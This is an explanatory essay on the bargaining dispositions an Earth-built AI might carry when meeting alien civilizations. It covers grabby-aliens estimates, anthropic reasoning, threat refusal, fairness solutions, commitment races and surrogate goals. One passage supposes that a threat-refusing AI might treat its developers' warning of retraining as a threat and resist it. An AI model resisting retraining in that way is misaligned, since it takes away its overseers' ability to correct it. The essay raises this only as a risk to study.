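# How an AI from Earth should be disposed to bargain with alien civilizations

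## What an encounter might be like, and why bargaining policy could be set in advance

If artificial intelligence built on Earth spreads into space, it or its successors may one day meet a civilization that arose elsewhere. An encounter here means the first causal contact between civilizations that arose independently. Machines would probably conduct it because, unlike living people, they can survive journeys of millions of years. How the machines from Earth should behave in an encounter is a question for game theory and astronomy, and researchers who study conflict between AI systems have recently taken it up too.

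In the simplest case, two expanding civilizations, each run by AI, reach the same cluster of galaxies from opposite sides, and both want it. Either could offer to divide the cluster, demand all of it, or threaten the other. Each arrives with a bargaining disposition, a lasting tendency that determines how it responds to offers, demands and threats, which it acquired before it knew anything about the other. Which disposition the AI from Earth should have matters only if there is another civilization to meet, and only if the AI cannot work out its policy on arrival.

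### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of what alien civilizations are out there. It divides civilizations into quiet and loud, and models the loud ones, which it calls grabby. A grabby civilization expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds and stops only where it meets another grabby civilization. The model has three parameters, each estimated from something known about Earth or the sky.

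One parameter is an exponent, n, which governs how the chance of advanced life grows with time. It comes from the "hard steps" model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. The model assumes that life must pass through n unlikely stages to reach something like humanity, and that each stage takes, on average, far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

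Earth's history allows a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. On the rare planet that completes them, the waits between steps and the time left at the end should be about equal on average. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years, and the roughly 1.1 billion that remain suggest about four steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of the planet becoming habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle value for n and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

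A power that high makes humanity look early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, and if their planets can host life, almost all civilizations should appear in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life would arise after today unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. They explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and that a species like ours can only appear before that happens.

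The second parameter is the rate at which grabby civilizations are born. It is estimated by treating humanity's present date as a typical birth date for one.

The third is the speed of expansion, and the evidence for it is that astronomers see no other civilizations. Because of a selection effect, this is weaker evidence that none exist than it seems. Suppose a civilization starts out a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of space. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, its light reaches us after one billion years and its ships after two, so we could watch it coming for a billion years. At nine-tenths of lightspeed, we could watch it for only about 110 million years. Most observers who could see a fast-moving neighbour would already have been overrun, so the surviving observers should expect to see an empty sky. From this Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilizations,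 if they exist, expand at more than half of lightspeed.

With its three parameters set, the published version of the model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Meeting times also vary widely within a single scenario. With expansion at half of lightspeed and n at 6, the middle half of simulated meetings falls between about 0.5 and 2.2 billion years from now, and 1 percent come within 19 million years.

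Hanson and colleagues deliberately leave what happens at the border out of their model, saying only that civilizations that meet might fight or might keep a peaceful frontier. Either way, the other civilization would also be an expanding one. It would control many galaxies and might have a head start of billions of years.

### Whether there is anybody to meet

Each of the three estimates has come under attack. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the assumptions that led Carter to posit hard steps in the first place, and offers an alternative on which something like humans was a more probable product of evolution. It does not claim to have falsified the older model. If the alternative is right, n could be low and the puzzle of our earliness fades, and with it the main reason for believing in a deadline. (A universe in which intelligence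 comes easily is hardly an empty one, though, so this objection hurts the argument more than it hurts the conclusion.)

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that we would see an expanding civilization. An infrared survey looked for galaxies whose starlight had largely been turned into waste heat and found no obvious case. That counts against conspicuous civilizations, but machines might spread without giving off so much heat. Hanson's group had already conceded part of this. If the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed, we can't infer from the empty sky how fast anyone is expanding, and the estimated date of contact becomes less certain.

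The deeper problem is what to infer from the fact that we exist here and now. This is called anthropic reasoning, and there are two competing rules for it. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as members of civilizations that have not yet expanded. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked from all the observers who might have existed, which favours hypotheses with more observers in your position.

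Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model with eight parameters and ran it under both rules in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. Under self-indication, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 percent. Under self-sampling, it is about 85 percent on Cook's middle set of prior assumptions, 64 percent on a set friendlier to life and 92 percent on a less friendly one. Hanson's group had implicitly used self-sampling, so the model seemed to fail under the group's own rule.

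Cook also thinks Hanson's group went wrong by comparing humanity with two different sets of observers. They estimated n by comparing us with observers on planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, as Earth does, but argued that we are early by comparing us with advanced life on all planets. He argues that using either comparison throughout removes the puzzle. Among Earth-like planets we are not especially early, because stars stop forming and such planets run out within about 50 billion years. Among all planets, our presence on a short-lived one is strong evidence that n is small or that long-lived planets are barren.

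Hanson answered in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this restates the original claim, since we must assume few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets only if there is no deadline. He blamed the disagreement on Cook's starting assumptions, in which the longest habitable lifetime has a median of about 10 billion years, although half of all planets last more than about 5,000 billion. Hanson's reply leaves a deadline as a possible explanation but does not show that it is the likeliest one. When Cook raised the median to 500 billion years, self-sampling still gave a probability of about 58 percent that we are alone. The result depends heavily on whether planets around red dwarfs, which are small and very long-lived stars, can support advanced life. Cook grants that if we were certain they could, self-sampling too would predict neighbours.

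Newer work has not settled the matter. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) leaves out the hard steps and considers only how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave of machines, how fast the wave moves, and how early such waves could begin. If they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of lightspeed, half the universe would be full by now with one galaxy in a million having launched one. Near lightspeed, one in a billion would be enough.

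What our existence implies about the launch rate again depends on whether we use self-sampling or self-indication. Self-sampling gives almost no guidance, since any observers would find themselves in whatever gaps remain. Under self-indication, the weight on a launch rate λ is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant set by the speed and the start date. The factor λ reflects that more launches go with more civilizations, and the exponential reflects that more launches leave less room for them. The weight is greatest when about 63 percent of the universe is full.

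Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a third approach, which considers both the chance that a given observer exists and the chance of being that observer rather than another. Unlike self-indication, it does not favour universes with many observers. They conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out life being rare.

Self-indication implies that alien neighbours are more common, but it also makes it less likely that anything from Earth will go out to meet them. Olson and Ord, in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), apply it to a model with a parameter for the fraction of human-stage civilizations that go on to expand. Self-indication gives more weight to worlds with many observers like us, and expanders leave less room for such observers to arise, so it lowers the estimate of that fraction. Cook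 gets the same result; in the world that best fits his evidence, about 2.5 percent of civilizations like ours ever expand.

The probability that alien civilizations exist ranges from perhaps one in ten to near certainty, depending on an unresolved dispute about the foundations of probability. A bargaining policy may never be used, so it should take little to maintain.

### Why the instructions would already be aboard

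If we have alien neighbours, the distances make it very hard to decide policy at the moment of contact. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and about 2.5 million to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Civilizations in the grabby aliens model hold much larger regions. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, a sphere containing 100,000 galaxies has a radius of about 230 million light-years, and one containing 30 million has a radius of about 1.5 billion. An outpost on the border that asked home, at the centre, for instructions would wait at least about 460 million years for an answer in the smaller sphere and 3 billion in the larger.

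Home would not have known about the neighbour before the meeting, either. Suppose two civilizations start expanding towards each other at the same moment, from a distance d apart and at speed s. Their frontiers meet halfway after a time d/2s, while the first light from each home reaches the other after d/c, where c is the speed of light. The frontiers therefore meet first whenever s is more than half of c. The speeds inferred from the grabby aliens model are in that range, so the typical meeting would take place between outposts before either home could have detected the other civilization. A much older neighbour would be visible sooner. The outposts themselves would have some warning. If the homes were a billion light-years apart and the frontiers moved at nine-tenths of lightspeed, the outposts would see the other civilization about 30 million years before meeting it, which would give them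 time to deliberate but not to consult home.

The first AI to leave Earth still doesn't have to carry the final version of its bargaining policy, because Earth can send amendments that will eventually catch up with the frontier. If a message leaves t years after the expansion began, it reaches a frontier moving at speed s when the expansion is t/(1 − s/c) years old. That is 2t at half the speed of light and 10t at nine-tenths. If the frontier moves at nine-tenths of lightspeed and contact comes a billion years after launch, an amendment must leave Earth within the first 100 million years to arrive in time. The outposts may also be very capable reasoners, but they cannot confer. A border between two such civilizations could involve millions of outposts, and unless they share a policy from the beginning, the other side may find that one of them will concede what the rest would refuse.

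There is a second reason to think about policy early. Cook suggests that humanity may hand control of the future to an artificial general intelligence, by design or by accident, and that some of its features could then be locked in, including its values, its decision theory and any commitments it has made. If so, choices made around the time it was built could still shape behaviour at a border hundreds of millions of years later. This is a conjecture about how AI development will go, and a system that keeps revising itself might keep nothing its builders gave it.

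### What bargaining means, and how it can fail

Four terms from bargaining theory come up constantly. A *threat* is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, where the harm would not otherwise be worth its cost to the threatener. An example is a civilization that announces it will burn up a star cluster it could have used itself unless its neighbour hands over another. (Announcing that it will defend its own territory, which it would do anyway, is only a warning.)

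A *commitment* is a step that binds an agent's later choices, and it is credible if the other side has good reason to believe it. For example, an outpost could rewrite its own code so that it cannot sign away more than half of a disputed region, then let the other side inspect the code. An *outside option* is what a party gets if the parties reach no agreement. A civilization has a good outside option if it can stop at the frontier and live comfortably on the galaxies it already has. A *bargaining failure* is an outcome, such as war or a carried-out threat, that is worse for both sides than some agreement they could have reached, as when two fleets wreck a cluster that each side would have been content to split.

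Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) is the most useful recent framework for explaining why very capable agents might fail in this way. It divides the dealings between two agents, Alice and Bob, into two phases.

In the earlier phase, the agents prepare. Each can commit to constraints on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. It can also constrain itself indirectly, by binding itself to a decision theory or delegating its remaining choices to a successor. It can open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments. Or it can do none of these and spend the time thinking and building new capabilities. By the end of this phase, each agent has settled on a single procedure, which DiGiovanni calls a program, that sets its demands based on facts about the other agent's program. One of his examples demands everything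 if it can prove the other side would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half and fights over any disagreement.

In the later phase, the programs interact. The agents report their demands and what each will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 percent and Bob 70 percent, each falls back on its outside option, which may be war. The later phase begins when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. A July 2026 revision of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that this moment depends on when the agents choose and verify their programs, and need not be a deadline imposed from outside.

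DiGiovanni mainly had AIs on Earth in mind, though he lists norms for space settlement among the things they might bargain over. The model also fits the border case. There, the earlier phase covers everything before the outposts can read each other's programs, and it could last a billion years. Galaxies normally have no information channel between them, whereas on Earth such a channel has to be closed deliberately.

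The model does not assume that the parties reach an equilibrium. Standard game theory usually predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best reply to what the other is actually doing, so the parties would rarely lock in incompatible demands. In a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why he thinks this prediction is unsafe. Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own. But if Alice foresees this, she has reason to make her program demand more if Bob looked first. Bob could instead write a program that lowers its demands whenever they conflict with hers, but she has the same reason to exploit that. Depending on how much risk he will accept, Bob may prefer to commit without looking. If Alice reasons the same way, two intelligent agents can end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

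One objection is that rational agents learn to predict each other. DiGiovanni replies that an agent's past behaviour in lower-stakes dealings with other parties is a poor guide to what it will do in the current one. This reply is stronger for civilizations that have never met than in the setting he wrote about, because they have no past behaviour to learn from. A second objection is that advanced agents will converge on the same way of deciding, and so will choose compatible demands without communicating. He answers that two agents can share a decision theory but still model the problem differently or find different evidence important. He claims only that nothing guarantees they will avoid a clash, which seems right.

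For an encounter with aliens, the model's weakest point is its assumption that every commitment is fully credible and neither side has private information. DiGiovanni acknowledges this simplification but doubts that relaxing it would change which remedies look best. He may be right about AIs built on one planet, from related hardware and with common inspectors. But an alien outpost would have to read unfamiliar code on unfamiliar machines and confirm that the code it was shown is the code that runs. If it could not, a disposition that works only when the other side can see it might have no effect.

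### Five proposals

There are five main proposals for how an AI from Earth should approach such a meeting. It could refuse to give in to threats, so that others do not benefit from making them. It could adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what its makers care about. Its makers would lose nothing if someone frustrated that goal. It could be open to compromise with agents whose values differ from its own. It could respect norms that older civilizations may already share, including those of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the cosmic host. Or it could expand early, before others take the galaxies it might have reached, so that it controls more of them at contact.

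The same four tests apply to each bargaining policy: whether it works if the other side is rational, whether it works if the other side is not, whether an alien can verify it, and what downsides it has if the AI never meets anybody.

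## Refusing to give in to threats

Threat-resistance is a policy of responding to threats so that making them does not benefit the threatener. In the simplest version, the AI always refuses to give in. Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, so a party that foresees a refusal has no reason to make the threat.

### A worked example

Suppose an alien demands 20 units of some resource from the AI from Earth and, if the AI refuses, will spend 5 units of its own to destroy 60 of Earth's. If the AI yields with probability p, the alien's expected gain is 20p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.2. An alien that expects the AI to yield less than one time in five therefore does better not to threaten it.

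The 60 units of damage do not appear in that calculation because whether the threat is profitable depends only on what the alien would gain by making it and lose by carrying it out. Threats are hardest to deter when the alien would lose little by carrying them out. If it lost 0.5 units by using the weapon instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.024, and the AI would have to refuse almost without exception.

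Refusing leads to losses if some threateners carry out their threats anyway. Let q be the share of threateners who would threaten a known refuser and then do the damage. An AI that always refuses loses 60q on average, while one that always yields loses 20, because everyone threatens it. Refusing is therefore better only if q is below one third. The AI can do slightly better than always refusing by yielding just under one time in five. This still deters every alien that responds to incentives, and it cuts the average loss to a threatener who isn't deterred from 60 to about 52, which raises the break-even share to about 38 percent.

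Assuming that the demand stays at 20 makes yielding look better than it is. An alien that knows the AI will always yield has no reason to stop at 20, since the AI would give up anything less than 60 to avoid losing 60. If the alien demands 59, refusing is better unless almost every threatener is stubborn. But an alien could also demand only 5 units while threatening the same damage, and then refusing would be better only if q were below one twelfth. In general, always refusing is better than always yielding when q is less than the demand divided by the damage.

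### The decision theory behind refusal

Once a threat has arrived, refusing it looks irrational. The AI loses 20 by yielding and 60 by refusing, and it can no longer prevent the threat. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) analyses a simpler version of this problem. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays her $1,000. Publication would cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each, and she cannot stop the program herself once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees payment.

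Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences. The program is already running, so the agent pays $1,000 to save $1,000,000. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, and here it also pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so it can safely blackmail agents of both kinds.

An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. The blackmailer's forecast depends on the same function, much as two working calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. If the function's output is "refuse", an accurate blackmailer foresees the refusal and never runs the program. Paying therefore means losing $1,000, while refusing means no blackmail, so the agent refuses, even if it has already received the blackmail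 letter.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to a similar policy. The agent chooses a plan that covers every observation it might make, based on which plan looks best before it has observed anything. It then keeps to the plan even if an observation makes another act tempting. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state their theory in terms of plans, and say that as far as they can tell this matters only in problems with several agents, which would include a meeting at a border.

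Functional decision theory recommends paying in some cases. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.09 percent. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so refusing is better. If the error rate were 0.11 percent, a refuser would lose $1,100 on average, and an agent following the theory would pay. This is the break-even rule from the worked example, with the error rate in place of q. An awkward consequence is that an alien known for misjudging its victims might be able to profit from that reputation.

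*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates another weakness of evidential decision theory with an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who is good at predicting AI systems asks it for $100 million, but sends the request in only two cases: there is no scandal and the researcher predicts that the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the researcher predicts that it won't. Paying cannot affect whether the scandal has happened, but an AI that follows evidential decision theory pays anyway, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. An alien could take resources from such an AI without threatening it.

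Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does best only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how an agent behaves and not on which theory it uses to decide. They also have no general method for working out which events depend on an agent's decision function. This is easy in the blackmail story because they stipulate a perfect predictor. An alien's threats might depend on a forecast of the AI's behaviour or on something else, and the AI may not be able to tell which.

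An AI can have a policy of refusing threats without anyone settling the dispute between these decision theories. Causal and evidential agents would both accept some loss for the chance to commit to refusing before any blackmail began. The builders of an AI that has not yet met an alien civilization still have that chance.

### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An AI that refuses threats needs a way to recognise them, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) shows that they can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. Suppose two players have to agree on how to split $100, and one of them would find anything less than $80 disastrous, so the other will probably concede the $80. This seems close to blackmail, but a player who holds out for $50 is also refusing to deal on other terms, and so is a barista who won't hand over a latte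 for less than $3.95.

The barista is not making a threat, because he would keep the coffee anyway if there were no sale. To apply this test, we need a baseline, which is what each party would have done if it had no hope of influencing the other. On Earth, law and custom usually supply one, but nobody owns an unsettled cluster of galaxies. If an alien says it will burn the cluster's stars for energy unless the AI pays, the AI has to work out whether the alien would have burned them anyway, and it may know very little about the alien's goals.

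The alien could also turn its threat into a warning by changing its goals. If it rewrote itself to enjoy burning stars, it would gain more than it lost by burning them. The AI could decide to treat goals adopted for leverage as threats too, but it would then need to know how the alien came to have its goals, and the alien controls those records.

Two parties that want to be fair may still disagree about what is fair. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the AI and the alien have 100 galaxies to divide. The AI has no use for more than 50, and the alien values every galaxy equally. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the AI about 33 and the alien about 67, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If the AI insists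 on at least 50 and the alien insists on at least 67, they will fight, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a way to soften refusal without rewarding exploitation. You may accept a bargain that is worse for you than the one you consider fair, but only if it is also worse for the other side. Suppose you think the fair outcome is 12 points each, while the other side thinks it is 11 for you and 13 for them. If you accepted 11 and 13, others would gain by claiming a skewed idea of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for them. This wastes some points, but both sides still do better than the 8 each they would get without an agreement.

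In a later version of the idea, the AI uses a lottery to decide whether to accept an unfair offer. Suppose 50 of 100 units is fair and the alien insists on keeping 60. The AI accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or about 83 percent. The alien then expects slightly less than 50, so it would have done better to offer an even split, while the AI still gets 40 units about five times in six. If the alien insists on keeping 90, the AI accepts just under 56 percent of the time. The probability has to be slightly below the exact ratio, because otherwise the alien would lose nothing by demanding more than half.

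The same calculation works for threats. Let F be the alien's fair payoff, D its payoff if the AI gives in, and c its loss if the AI refuses. The AI can safely give in with any probability below (F + c)/(D + c). The table compares the unfair split and the alien's threat with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. In this version, a driver who forces the other to swerve gains 5 points, a crash loses each driver 100 points, and the fair result is an average of 2 points.

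| Situation | F | D | c | Limit on the chance of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alien insists on keeping 60 of 100 units | 50 | 60 | 0 | 83% |
| The other driver refuses to swerve | 2 | 5 | 100 | 97% |
| The alien demands 20 units and would spend 5 on the damage | 0 | 20 | 5 | 20% |

In Chicken, you can deter a bully while nearly always giving way, because even a 3 percent chance of a crash wipes out the other driver's gain from bullying. Refusing at random a small fraction of the time helps much less against the alien, because it loses little by using its weapon.

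With this rule, the AI no longer has to decide whether a demand is a threat or a tough offer. In the dispute over 100 galaxies, it would accept the alien's demand for 67 about three times in four, whereas strict refusal would make conflict certain. But it needs to know the alien's payoffs and have some idea of a fair outcome. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of fairness. He acknowledged that there is no standard way to split utility evenly, because stretching or shifting an agent's utility scale doesn't change what the agent does. He hoped that incentives would lead everyone to the same "Galactic Schelling Point", a solution that stands out enough for everyone to settle on it without communicating. Nobody has shown that minds with separate origins would find the same one.

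### The ROSE value

The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), proposed on the online forum LessWrong in 2022, is an attempt to define a fair outcome that threats do not affect. It is meant to improve on the older CoCo value ("cooperative-competitive"). To find the CoCo value, you work out what would happen if each party tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and then split the gains from cooperating instead. Under the CoCo value, a party can therefore increase its share by building a more harmful weapon.

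Suppose an alien has three options in a contested region. Its favourite gives it 40 units and the AI 10. A more cooperative option gives the alien 30 and the AI 40, the largest total of the three. The third option is to use a weapon, which leaves the alien with 35 and the AI with minus 60. The AI can't do anything except pay the alien. If the alien had no weapon, the CoCo value would be 50 for the alien and 20 for the AI. The weapon changes this to 82.5 for the alien and minus 12.5 for the AI.

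The ROSE value is 40 for the alien and 30 for the AI, with or without the weapon. The AI gives the alien 10 units in return for choosing the cooperative option, so the alien ends up with as much as its favourite option would have given it. The weapon makes no difference because an alien that cared only about its own payoff would never use it.

If both sides have moves, the calculation averages over the two orders of play. Whoever goes first chooses an action, then pays the other side just enough to respond in the way that maximises the two sides' combined payoff. Let S₁ and S₂ be the most that each party could gain by going first, and M the largest combined payoff available. The first party's ROSE value is (M + S₁ − S₂)/2 and the second's is (M + S₂ − S₁)/2. In the example, M is 70, the AI's figure is 30 and the alien's is 40. A free button that destroys a fixed amount of the other side's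 payoff does not help, because it reduces the combined payoff by as much as it reduces the payment the other side requires.

The proposal includes a proof that, in the simple case where one side can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. These include that neither side gets less than it could secure alone, and that adding free destruction buttons doesn't change the solution. This is encouraging because aliens who accepted the same conditions would reach the same answer. A similar proof for the general two-party case needs conditions that are less obvious.

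The assumptions are demanding. Each side must know the other's options and payoffs, and they must be able to transfer something they both value to each other. Without such transfers, there may be several ROSE points, and the two sides will have to bargain over which one to use.

A more serious limitation is that the ROSE value gives full protection only against unconditional destruction. The threats that matter here are conditional ones, in which the alien will destroy something unless the AI complies. Making such threats can still benefit the alien, although the benefit depends on what it gains from compliance and not on how much the AI would suffer. If both sides became very good at making conditional threats, each would have a roughly even chance of getting its way. The proposer later found a candidate that avoids this problem, but it still needs a lot of work.

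### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that trying to resist threats can itself lead to war. He describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how their options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They are bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can control the other. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought things through, and if both do so without knowing about each other's commitments, those commitments may clash.

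The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* compares this to Chicken, where a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, unless the other driver does the same. In its version of the game, both drivers get 0 if both swerve and lose 10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. Drivers who are not in equilibrium could crash far more often.

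In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war. He thinks updateless decision theory doesn't solve this problem, because adopting it is like making a great many commitments at once, and an agent still has to decide how long to think before adopting it.

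Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit too early, because each has an individual incentive to do so even though all would benefit if everyone learned more first. An AI may therefore make its commitments before it is as wise as it will become. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its code. And people do fight when there is no authority over them, as there would be none over civilizations that have just met. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

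Supporters of probabilistic rejection have a more direct answer. Committing first helps only if the other party then gives in. An AI that accepts a demand for 60 just under five times in six will do so whenever the alien committed to it, so the alien gains nothing by hurrying. This works against an alien that has correctly predicted the AI's policy. But an alien might have committed to 60 long ago, on a guess that most others would concede, and then avoided learning more in case that weakened its position. It would have the same reasons for standing firm as we do. Probabilistic rejection reduces the damage from such a clash but does not prevent it.

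The parties could also make commitments that waste little when their demands add up to slightly more than the whole. A reader's comment on DiGiovanni's bargaining model gives an example in which each side is committed to taking 51 percent of a resource. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with 47 percent, so they lose only 6 percent of the resource, when rigid commitments might have made them lose all of it.

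Civilizations that have not met probably have less incentive to hurry into commitments than AIs on one planet do, because they cannot see each other's commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. However, by committing "first" Kokotajlo means committing before learning about the other side's commitments, regardless of which side commits earlier in time. An AI might learn a good deal about aliens before contact by modelling what they are likely to do, and that could start a race to commit without any signal passing between them.

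Strangers, however, are more likely to separately make commitments that clash. Rivals on Earth can monitor each other and may discover a dangerous commitment early enough to adapt. Two distant civilizations could hold incompatible policies for hundreds of millions of years before either found out, which is a reason to consider delaying some commitments until more is known.

### Threateners who ignore incentives

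Refusal deters only those who respond to incentives, and evolution has not made humans respond to them consistently. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, even when they play only once and rejection only costs them money. Aliens might have similar dispositions and pass them on to their AIs. Their AIs might also have picked up habits in training that make no sense in dealings with strangers, or they might be wrong about how we will respond.

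All of this would raise q, the share of threateners who carry on regardless. One reply is that the AI should respond to what a threatener does and ignore the reasons for it. If it gave in to aliens that seemed immune to incentives, other aliens would have a reason to make themselves immune, which could raise q further. This reply is good if the aliens chose their disposition with potential victims in mind. If they are stubborn for some other reason, each refusal loses 60 units and deters nobody.

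This objection is much worse between strangers. AI developers on Earth can study each other's systems, many of which learn from the same human writing. We have no sample of alien civilizations from which to estimate q. You might hope that civilizations which waste resources on futile threats would lose out to others. But in the grabby aliens model, a civilization may expand for hundreds of millions of years before it meets anyone, and in that time there is selection for speed but very little for skill in bargaining with strangers. If the threatened damage is a thousand times the demand, refusal is better only when q is below 0.1 percent, and nobody can be that confident about aliens. (Surrogate goals are an attempt to make the damage harmless, so that less depends on q.)

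### Whether an alien could know our policy

An alien decides whether to threaten the AI based on what it believes about the AI's policy, and that belief may be wrong. In the worked example, an alien that thinks the AI has a 50 percent chance of yielding expects to gain 7.5 units by making the threat. If the AI then refuses, the AI loses 60 units, compared with 20 if it yields. In a single encounter, refusing is worse for the AI than yielding unless the alien can tell beforehand that the AI will refuse.

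The verification objection worsens most between strangers, because they share neither hardware nor inspectors. An alien might still infer that an AI refuses threats without inspecting it. If the alien has worked through the same game theory, it may expect any AI capable of running an interstellar civilization to refuse. In the worked example, the alien is deterred if it believes the chance of yielding is below 20 percent, and general reasoning about advanced minds might be enough to convince it of that. If the alien lost only 0.5 units by using its weapon, it would have to be about 98 percent sure of a refusal to be deterred, and it is hard to see how it could be that sure about a mind it has never met.

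Probabilistic rejection copes best with disagreements about fairness, but it is harder for strangers to verify than flat refusal. An alien could not tell from a single acceptance whether the AI accepts such offers 83 percent of the time or always, and would also have to trust the AI's source of randomness.

The AI could also build a reputation after contact. If an alien carries out a threat at one outpost and gains nothing, it has a reason not to try again at the next. In the worked example, the AI loses as much by refusing once as by yielding three times, so refusing is better if it prevents a long series of demands. But each side would have to spread the news among its own outposts, which would take millions of years on a border millions of light-years long.

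Training an AI to refuse to give in to threats could cause trouble on Earth even if the AI never meets an alien civilization, because it would probably treat threats from people the same way. If its developers warned that they would retrain it unless it changed its behaviour, it might mistake this for a threat and resist.

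## Surrogate goals that make carried-out threats harmless

An AI that refuses threats is still harmed whenever somebody carries one out. A surrogate goal is meant to make carried-out threats harmless. The AI's makers give it an extra goal about something they don't care about, and the AI responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against what they do care about. If a threatener targets the extra goal and carries out the threat, the makers lose nothing.

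Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, named the idea and illustrated it with a story. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice might still pay, because the sphere would horrify her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a platinum sphere instead of killing her.

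Few people could change their own goals like this, but the makers of an AI might be able to choose its goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

A worthless monument at a border between civilizations could serve the same purpose as the sphere. Suppose the AI from Earth builds one in the contested region, and an alien would have to spend 5 units to destroy it. In the last section's example, the alien demanded 20 units and could spend the same 5 to destroy 60 units of things that matter. If the AI yields half the time, its makers lose 20 units when it yields and 60 when it doesn't, an average of 40. If the alien threatens the monument instead, the makers lose 20 units when the AI yields and nothing when it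 doesn't, an average of 10. The alien's expected gain is 7.5 units either way, because it gets the 20 units equally often and spends 5 when the AI refuses.

### When the alien would threaten the monument

The alien will threaten the monument instead of what the AI really values only if doing so serves the alien at least as well. The threat to the monument must therefore take no more resources to make and carry out, the AI must respond to it in the same way, and the alien must believe that the AI will do so.

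If destroying the monument took 8 units, the alien would expect to gain only 6 by threatening it, so it would go back to threatening the 60 units that matter. Over time, the surrogate threat could also become easier or harder to carry out relative to the real one. Baumann points out that platinum spheres might become easy to make if mining improved, or hard to make if other industries used up the platinum. He suggests choosing a surrogate goal that is about as vulnerable as the original one in any circumstances, or even a rule that picks a new surrogate goal for each set of circumstances.

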